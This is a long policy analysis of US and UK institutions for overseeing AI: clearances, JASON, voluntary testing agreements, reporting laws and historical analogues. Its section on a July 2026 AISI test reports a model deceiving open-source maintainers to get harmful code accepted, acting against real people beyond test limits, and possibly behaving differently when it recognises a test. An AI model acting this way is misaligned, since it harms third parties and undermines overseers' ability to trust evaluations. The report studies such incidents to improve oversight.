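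Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. Supporters of closing OTA said that its reports took too long and that other agencies, universities and the National Academies could give the same advice. Some Republicans also thought it biased, partly because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress ended its funding, and it closed in September 1995.

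Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still exists on paper and lawmakers could reopen it by funding it. They have tried several times, most seriously in 2019, when the House included $6 million for a new OTA in a spending bill, but the final version left the money out. That year, a study Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies instead.

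GAO had already taken over some of the work, starting a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and setting up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Congress waited seven years for a partial substitute and 24 years for a permanent one, although GAO had money, offices and a good reputation throughout. Most of that delay was political, since GAO began the trial soon after Congress asked for it.

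OTA's reports survive in public archives, and scholars still use them. When OTA closed, however, legislators lost the staff they could ask whether a 1988 conclusion still held. GAO's team now answers such questions, but it had to build its own relationships with committees, as OTA's staff had done over two decades.

### Which protections worked

OTA's name and powers were protected by law, but it still closed because Congress had to approve its funding every year. US AISI had no law of its own, yet it kept staff and a budget after a hostile change of administration. Obernolte's proposal to write the office into law would therefore help with only some of its problems. A statute could require the office to publish its evaluations, give its director a fixed term and prevent the White House from borrowing its senior staff. The office would still depend on Congress to approve its budget every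 year, as OTA did.

Being part of NIST seems to have protected the AI office most. NIST supplied an acting head whenever the office needed one, along with a publication series and a reputation for careful measurement that predates AI. NIST was also less of a target than a separate safety agency would have been, because businesses rely on its standards. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department and could not stop the secretary from renaming the office or sharing control of it with the White House.

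Career staff protect institutional memory less than they seem to. Federal employees are easiest to dismiss in their first year or two, so the cuts threatened in 2025 were especially dangerous to an institute that was 15 months old. Older offices lose people to retirement instead, as the weapons programme did when the people who had made Fogbank reached retirement age. Written methods can preserve some of what departing staff know, and the hijacking tests suggest that such methods can help an office through several changes of leadership if people keep using them.

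Outside partners may have helped in ways that are harder to prove. UK AISI has its own record of the tests it ran with the US office, which Washington cannot withdraw. Senator Budd's letter came three weeks before CAISI published its next evaluation, but CAISI had completed the assessment on 8 July and might have released it anyway.

Paid handovers would be another fairly cheap protection. Suppose the office has 40 employees and loses 32% of them a year, the rate among congressional staff. Hiring each of the 13 replacements three months early, to work beside the person leaving, would cost about $800,000 a year at the prices assumed above, or 8% of the office's budget. Handovers would not help when the White House removes a director after four days.

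## Security clearances and trusted scientific advisers

A new employee who takes over secret work needs a security clearance, the government's permission for a named person to see classified information. American contractors now wait six to eight months for one on average. Officials must also trust an expert's judgement, and that trust takes years to earn. Clearances and trust both matter more to AI experts than they did a year ago, because the US government has made its security agencies partly responsible for testing frontier models.

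### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. He gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the government and developers choose those partners together. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

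The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds are classified and that the White House would not release the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Developers of open-source models had mostly not seen it, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

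Events in June had already made the scheme look less voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access |
| 26 June | At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the government had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
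| 3 August | The White House announced that the framework was finished |

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these steps together as a licensing regime without a law behind it. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

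A researcher without a clearance cannot find out what score makes a model "covered", or check whether the test was sound. The secrecy keeps the scores from criminals and makes it harder for a developer to train a model to stay just under the threshold. The order covers only hacking, and companies and UK AISI still publish their own evaluations, so outsiders have lost more access to the government's judgement than to the evidence as a whole.

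### How someone gets a clearance

People cannot apply for a security clearance themselves. Their employer decides that a job requires access to secrets and starts the process, according to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. Applicants must be US citizens sponsored by a government agency, according to RAND. They fill in a long form about their homes, jobs, travel, debts, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money and drug use.

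Even with a clearance, a person may see classified information only if their job requires it, a condition known as "need to know". The most sensitive programmes also each keep their own list of approved people. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance may therefore know nothing about the NSA's tests of AI models until someone adds her to the list.

The latest official clearance times are DCSA's averages for contractors, reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, and the government-wide figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

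| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases, April to June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| – starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| – investigation | 59 | 97 |
| – decision | 117 | 126 |
| Whole government, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Government's target | 40 days | 75 days |

Most of the time a clearance takes is probably spent queueing. For contractors, the decision takes longer than the investigation, even though it mainly involves reading a finished file. The government-wide time for the tier that includes Top Secret fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 two quarters later, so the government can speed up the process when it tries. These figures deserve some caution, because GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed for 2024 were inaccurate, and that many of the times reported between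 2020 and 2024 were too short.

For an outside adviser, the wait is much too long to start when a model arrives. Suppose the NSA receives a model for 30 days and on the first day asks for a Top Secret clearance for an AI expert. At the contractor average, the clearance would arrive 213 days after the preview ended. The agency needs to have cleared people ready, and a simple rule from the study of queues gives the number of applications it must keep going:

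applicants in process = replacements per year × wait in years

If the agency wants ten outside experts and each stays three years, it replaces about 3.3 a year. With a wait of 243 days, or two thirds of a year, it should always have two or three people in process.

Clearance holders also lose access when the job that required it ends, and under the government's new rules anyone who has been away for more than five years goes through initial vetting again. For those who stay, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records have largely replaced the investigations once repeated every few years.

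### Why AI researchers find it harder

Many of the best AI researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38% of the top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become American citizens and can hold clearances. The others generally cannot, though in rare cases the government gives a foreign specialist limited access.

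Citizens with parents, friends or co-authors abroad can still qualify for a clearance, but adjudicators have to decide whether a foreign government could put pressure on them through those people. A researcher with family in Beijing and a dozen Chinese co-authors will have much more to explain than a physicist who has spent her career at Los Alamos. Such ties also make someone useful in unofficial talks with Chinese scientists, so it can be hard for one person to have both a clearance and good connections in China.

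Shares in an AI company can also create a conflict of interest. Federal law generally bars government employees, including part-time advisers, from working on matters that affect their own investments. Holdings of up to $15,000 are exempt in a case about a particular listed company. Many engineers at frontier developers own far more than that and would have to sell shares or stay out of the decisions where they would help most. Selling may not always be enough, since the White House dropped a CAISI director over his past at Anthropic.

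Small research groups face another obstacle, because an organisation needs its own clearance to hold classified material. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a trade guide, says that a company cannot sponsor itself and needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. DCSA gives no estimate of how long the process takes. A nonprofit that tests AI models could therefore have excellent staff but nowhere to read a secret report.

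### Quick routes

One way the government can avoid the wait is to grant an interim clearance after a few basic checks while the investigation continues. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance FAQ*, an older guide, estimates a few days for interim Secret and one or two months longer for interim Top Secret. The government can withdraw an interim clearance at any time, and it rarely allows interim access to the most sensitive programmes, where an AI adviser might need it.

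Preliminary decisions also let about 80% of workers start before the final result, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. In the spring of 2026 these decisions took an average of 24 days for the tier that includes Top Secret. New workers may not be able to see classified information, but they can learn the job in the meantime.

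Borrowing someone who already has a clearance is much faster than clearing someone new. Within the Defense Department, accepting another office's vetting takes about two days. A 1970 law lets universities, national laboratories and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four. An AI expert from Los Alamos or Livermore could therefore join a testing team within weeks. But the laboratories can lend only their own staff, and frontier developers employ most of the people who know the newest models.

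One day of access may be enough for a single briefing. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to dozens of bank security staff to watch a classified video briefing about who was attacking the banks' websites. In early 2018 the Department of Homeland Security did the same for state election officials before the midterm elections, because only about 20 of 150 had received full clearances. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidential candidates can also start clearances for members of their transition teams before an election. The government can therefore decide quickly when it wants to share information. These routes work less well when it needs advice, because checking a test takes an expert longer than an afternoon.

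### JASON

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly professors, who spend several weeks each summer studying secret problems for the US government. In the summer of 1958 three Princeton professors, including the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner, brought younger scientists to Washington to learn about military problems. Marvin Goldberger and a few other physicists in their thirties then set up JASON through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, and the group held its first summer study in 1960. Ann Finkbeiner tells the story in her 2006 book *The Jasons*.

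The group took only about two years to organise, but it relied on much older trust. Wheeler and Wigner had worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, as had Goldberger in his early twenties. Officials who had known Wheeler and Wigner for fifteen years were willing to listen to the people the two men recommended.

JASON has always chosen its own members. Existing members look for scientists who are distinguished in their fields, and newcomers work beside people who have done the work for decades. Newcomers hear the same briefings and learn which claims from generals and contractors to question further. Officials come to know the younger members through the older ones. Freeman Dyson and Richard Garwin each took part for more than forty years, so each worked with several generations of newcomers. Assuming members stay for twenty years on average, about 5% leave each year, compared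 with 32% of congressional staff.

The group has defended this way of choosing people. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted JASON to admit members the agency had picked. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its support. A more senior Pentagon office took over the contract later that year.

In March 2019, the Pentagon's research office decided to end JASON's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that managed the group. The public found out in April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing. Within weeks, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency offered a temporary contract, partly because it wanted its own studies done that summer. The National Science Foundation also used JASON that year to study foreign influence on research. In December, Congress directed the Pentagon to engage JASON again, this time through the office responsible for buying weapons.

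JASON survived because it had more than one customer, supporters in Congress, and members who kept their university salaries. The Office of Technology Assessment had full-time staff and only one customer, and it closed when that customer stopped paying. A gap of a few months in JASON's work could not do much harm to decades-old relationships, though several summers without work might have led the younger members to leave.

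The test ban benefited from trust in cleared scientific advisers. In 1995 American officials disagreed over whether a treaty should allow very small nuclear tests to check that old warheads still worked. A JASON panel led by Sidney Drell, which included experienced weapon designers, concluded that the United States did not need such tests to maintain confidence in its weapons. On 11 August President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on tests of any size. Seismologists could advise him on detecting foreign tests, but he needed people with access to warhead designs to reassure him that American weapons would work without testing.

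JASON's record on AI is less impressive. In a 2017 report for the Pentagon, it saw a revolution under way in AI but no current signs of one in artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad, human-like abilities. Many AI researchers would have agreed, but soon afterwards language models began to improve very quickly. A panel's standing in physics is weak evidence that it will judge AI well, and a similar group for AI would need members who have trained large models themselves.

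### Clearance and standing

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, lost his clearance on 29 June 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission voted against him a day before his advisory contract expired. Most physicists still admired him. Edward Teller, who had testified that he would prefer the country's vital interests to be in other hands, kept his clearance. But the government published the testimony that June, and when Teller visited Los Alamos soon afterwards, an old friend refused to shake his hand.

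In a few days, Oppenheimer lost his clearance and Teller lost his standing among many of his colleagues, after each had held them for more than a decade. A government can restore a clearance by signing a form, although the Energy Department did not cancel the decision against Oppenheimer until 2022, long after his death. Teller remained influential with officials but never regained his standing with those colleagues.

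An AI adviser could suddenly lose standing by leaking a test result, or by vouching for a model that then caused serious damage. Standing also depends on the audience. Officials may value former employees of frontier developers for their knowledge, while the public suspects them of still working for their old employer. Giving more experts security clearances would not remove that suspicion.

### Captured or silenced

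Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, warned Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people with access to high-level secrets soon stop listening to those without it. Ellsberg said they keep wondering what others would think if they knew the same secrets. Access can also limit what people say in public. Many people with high-level access must submit their writing for government review for the rest of their lives, and an adviser who criticises an agency may worry about not being invited back. An AI scientist who accepts a clearance might therefore become less useful to the public.

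JASON's history gives this objection some support. In 1966 its members concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping the flow of men and supplies to the south, but the public learned of this only when the *New York Times* published the Pentagon Papers in 1971. The same scientists had proposed a barrier of electronic sensors, which the military then used to direct more bombing. In 1982 William Happer, a physicist and JASON member, suggested using a laser to create an artificial star so that telescopes could correct for atmospheric blurring. The military kept the idea secret until 1991, although French astronomers published a similar one in 1985.

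The case for cleared advisers is that somebody has to check secret claims, and only people with clearances can. A 1966 study by cleared scientists helped turn the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, against the bombing of North Vietnam. Outside critics could not have done this with the same authority. Cleared advisers can also speak in public without revealing secrets. Richard Garwin chaired a White House panel that advised against paying for a supersonic airliner. When the Nixon administration withheld the panel's report, he testified against the aircraft in Congress using public information. Congress ended the funding in 1971. Garwin advised governments for decades afterwards, but Nixon abolished the science advisory committee Garwin had served on.

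Garwin had a secure career outside government and a reputation that officials could not easily ignore. A young AI researcher whose next job depends on a clearance would take a bigger risk, so the reply holds best for people who are already established. It also depends on outsiders being able to question the official account, which is a reason to leave some good experts without clearances.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order's arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, including ones run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, assess the tests. These centres already have cleared staff and secure rooms, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. However, they depend on the Defense Department,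 which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Outside experts could then at least debate where the threshold should be. For the secret part, an agency could promise before a study starts to publish an unclassified summary, so that scientists who reach an unwelcome conclusion don't have to fight for the summary's release.

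## Sharing sensitive information between AI developers and governments

Government testers need a company's permission to examine its unreleased AI models, and in the United States and Britain companies give it voluntarily. Companies may hold back because they might lose trade secrets or give officials grounds to restrict their products, and officials may be wary of basing decisions on evidence that the company chose for them. Officials and engineers who have worked together for years can overcome these concerns, but pilot projects and legislation have produced arrangements that depend less on personal trust.

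### What the two sides share

Companies give testers access to models before public release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would misbehave if given the chance. Testers often want a version without classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so they can find out the most a model can do.

Companies also share the safeguards themselves. In 2025 Anthropic gave American and British testers prototypes of its classifiers. The testers found ways around them, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system. The same year, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse with companies to deal with software vulnerabilities,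 according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Accounts of incidents are the most embarrassing thing to share, because they show that something has already gone wrong.

Companies fear leaks because a description of a safeguard detailed enough for a tester would also help an attacker. They also fear how officials will respond to bad news. The June 2026 export controls on Mythos and Fable came after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass the models' guardrails (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The government later restored access, but companies now have a reason not to disclose weak guardrails they find.

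Governments worry about being misled when they test AI models. The company decides which version of a model to hand over, when, and for how long, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Testers may also see less than the developer does. In a British test in July 2026, testers read summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning written by a smaller Anthropic model, which once produced a refusal instead of a summary, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. Officials also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that learned them could train its next model to pass.

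### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would share information about risks with governments. The promises had no deadlines or penalties. At the Bletchley summit that November, leading developers also agreed to let governments test new models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given the UK AI Safety Institute access to models before release.

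OpenAI and Anthropic made the first formal American agreements in August 2024, 13 months after the White House promises. Each agreed to give US AISI access to major new models before and after release and to do joint research on reducing risks. Britain signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July.

Johnson describes the American office's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic under President Trump as informal. In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it had published only a handful. NIST lists CAISI's current role as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified tests.

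The agreements took little more than a year to set up, much of it spent creating an office that could sign them. They also cost little to maintain. Their weakness is that either the company or the government can stop cooperating at any time.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear weapons are the hardest subject for a company to test its models on without help. American law treats information about how to design a nuclear weapon as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so engineers without clearances cannot know whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons programme, has staff who can judge this, but it cannot give a company the correct answers to check against.

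Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024. For about a year, government specialists questioned Claude in a secure setting. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a student's question about reactors, written so that the company could use it without seeing the NNSA's secrets. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because it did not want to hand over customers' conversations for testing, it tested the classifier on a few hundred prompts it had made up.

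Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, 16 months after the work began, and was already using it on some of Claude's traffic. It reported about 96% accuracy and no false alarms on a few hundred invented prompts. That test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

Some of the 16 months probably could not have been shortened by adding people, since the specialists had to learn how the model behaved before they could write useful warning signs. The NNSA's existing staff and secure computers shortened the work, whereas a new testing body would first have had to wait for clearances. Other developers could copy the method in less time than it took to develop. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

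### The Pentagon dispute

While Anthropic was cooperating with the nuclear agency, it was also selling to the armed forces. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department insisted that its AI suppliers accept any lawful use.

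Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

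The department argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The disagreement was harder to settle because a company cannot see what soldiers do with its model on a secret network, and a commander cannot be sure that a supplier with objections will keep the model running.

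The dispute was about use rather than testing, but it gave every developer evidence that the government might punish a company over a disagreement. Even so, the exchange of technical information continued. In April, with the lawsuits under way, Anthropic said it was discussing the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview with government officials. By September it was vetting biologists who wanted access to Mythos 5.1, through a programme it said it had developed in partnership with the US government. Cooperation probably survived because it ran through different agencies, as civilian nuclear cooperation with China did after the Cox Report, and because both sides wanted it. Officials alarmed by Mythos had good reason to keep talking to the company that made it.

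### The British test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (July 2026) describes agents working through simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on and turned the developers' cyber classifiers off, which was common practice. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. One of the project's maintainers refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

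Such behaviour occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and in one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models completed 44 runs without an incident.

| Date in 2026 | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and alerted the testers, who stopped all the runs within an hour |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public about three earlier incidents in its own testing |
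| By 4 August | AISI told GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and the two notified the users whom the model had contacted |
| 4 August | AISI published a summary and a technical report |
| 1 September | Anthropic raised its published estimate of alignment risk |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation |

AISI went public a week after the discovery, before it knew why the model had behaved this way. It did not publish when it had told Anthropic and OpenAI. In a statement on 4 August, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with AISI while conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI did not name the software project. The Cabinet Office did not immediately tell The Record whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer crimes.

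In this incident, the government failed to contain a company's model, the reverse of the usual worry about leaks. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and that nobody was monitoring the runs live. Some of its instructions also wrongly led the agent to treat the task as impossible without breaking the limits. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. A developer that lends a model with its filters off has to trust the tester's precautions, and AISI's frank account of the incident gave developers a way to judge its own.

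The October investigations benefited from being separate. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar results with other companies' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) separately examines the nine runs. Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they reached different conclusions on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic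 has a commercial interest in the first explanation, and a single joint report might have hidden the disagreement.

The information also changed Anthropic's public position. In the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, including its own and AISI's.

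Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show that a company can mislead others without meaning to. Anthropic first found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR to review in August. It was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An official who relied on the July count of three would have been wrong, although Anthropic had reported everything it knew.

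### Washington and the British testers

Four weeks after AISI's disclosure, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The evidence suggests that Anthropic did so because of the US government, rather than to punish AISI for publishing. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to American organisations and mentioned talks with the US government about adding foreign ones. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

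The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which records that AISI tested OpenAI's most advanced model in early September, before its release. American testers may have finished testing that model sooner, or the White House may have applied its policy unevenly.

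The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). So for about six weeks, AISI could not be sure of seeing Anthropic's best model early, although its relationship with the company was still good enough for them to publish investigations on the same day. In the equation for channels, K was high and P had fallen close to zero.

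### Why pilots confess to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning other airlines.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses in aviation and promised limited immunity to people who used it. But the FAA also licenses pilots and punishes those who break its rules, so pilots and air traffic controllers were reluctant to confess mistakes to it. The FAA asked NASA, which understood flying and had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

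When pilots report a mistake to NASA, they put their name and contact details on a detachable strip of the form. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and air traffic controllers, read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the pilot and send the strip back, so NASA has no name to reveal. NASA adds the report to a public database and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards.

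The FAA may not use the pilot's report to punish her. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it will still waive the fine or suspension if she broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days, and had not broken another in the previous five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities.

The second rule makes reporting worthwhile even for a selfish pilot. Suppose the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering a violation, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in lost pay. The expected loss is

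0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000

A form that takes half an hour to fill in removes nearly all of that loss. The pilot only has to believe that NASA will return the strip, even if she doesn't know or like anyone at the FAA. Every year without a breach makes NASA's promise easier to believe. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The system opened about 16 months after the crash, and within about a year of the earlier scheme that pilots had distrusted. That is a very short time in which to build trust. The FAA relied on NASA's reputation, and it replaced a promise about how officials would behave with a procedure that anyone could check. But the reports cannot show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to report, and some file mainly for the protection.

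### Duties to report in California and the EU

Legislatures can also require developers to share information. California did so with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the European Union did so with its AI Act, which has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
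| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can require access to a model on the European market to evaluate it. California cannot make a developer hand over a model. Its emergency office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027, but it keeps the incident reports out of public records.

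The British test would probably have fallen outside both laws. SB 53 covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In the British test, in July, nobody was hurt, the model deceived strangers instead of its developer, and the tester was a foreign government. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property.

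Near misses are the largest gap in the reporting requirements. Neither the EU law nor California's requires a company to describe a safeguard that almost failed, or to give testers a model before release. The EU law also excludes purely military uses and most research on a model before it goes on the market. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer finds an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January.

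The American government has also moved towards mandatory rules. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Until then, Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements on developers.

### A neutral collector for AI incidents

A scheme like NASA's could collect the near misses that these laws leave out, but AI companies would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. If only five companies could have trained the model in a report, the details would usually reveal which one did. Anonymity could still protect an engineer who reports a problem at her own company, especially if it has thousands of staff.

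Immunity also gives developers little reason to report if they face no penalty, so reporting laws could help a voluntary scheme by creating penalties. California could waive SB 53's fine for a developer that promptly reports its near misses to a neutral body. That waiver would not cover crimes, and The Record's question about the police shows that an AI agent's conduct in a test might count as one. Legislators would have to decide whether a developer or tester that reports such conduct faces prosecution.

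The neutral body is harder to find. It would need NASA's combination of technical skill, a good reputation and no power to punish. CAISSI has the skill, but its leadership is unsettled and officials close to the president now share control of it. AISI has shown that it will publish its mistakes, but American companies may hesitate to report theirs to a foreign government, especially if Washington objects.

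METR's agreement to investigate the incidents in Anthropic's own tests comes closest to NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme. According to Anthropic, the agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows employees to tell it confidential information. But it initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic, the company under investigation, must consent to any extension. NASA's scheme has operated for fifty years, and no airline can end it.

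## Institutions created within months of a crisis

NASA opened its reporting scheme for pilots 16 months after the crash that prompted it, and some larger institutions took less time. Such cases are the strongest evidence against the need to build early. If a government in a crisis can create a working institution within a year, a donor who spends ten years preparing may be wasting money. Whether that is so depends largely on what the founders already had to work with when the crisis came.

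| Institution | Trigger | First result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | In service, August 1963 | 10 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | In force, October 1963 | 12 months |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | First plant evaluations, 1980 | 9 to 21 months |
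| US Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Took over its agencies, March 2003 | 18 months |
| UK Vaccine Taskforce | Covid-19, January 2020 | First vaccination, December 2020 | 11 months |
| UK AISI | Success of ChatGPT, from November 2022 | First published tests of models, May 2024 | 18 months |

### The hotline and the 1963 treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a letter that took about twelve hours to reach him in translation. Two days later, to save time, Moscow used a radio broadcast to deliver Khrushchev's offer to remove the missiles. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct line on 20 June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. They chose teleprinters over telephones so that each side would have a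 written text and time to think.

The hotline needed less preparation than any other institution in the table. Engineers leased existing telegraph cables through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Both governments had included faster communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals earlier in 1962, and an American magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had campaigned for a direct line since 1960. But the hotline did not require a long friendship or a tested method, and it had neither.

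The line still exists, and its operators have tested it every hour, at first with passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain on the American side. American and Soviet leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The Chinese military left a similar line unanswered in 2023, so the equipment probably mattered less than the missile crisis, which had given Washington and Moscow a reason to answer.

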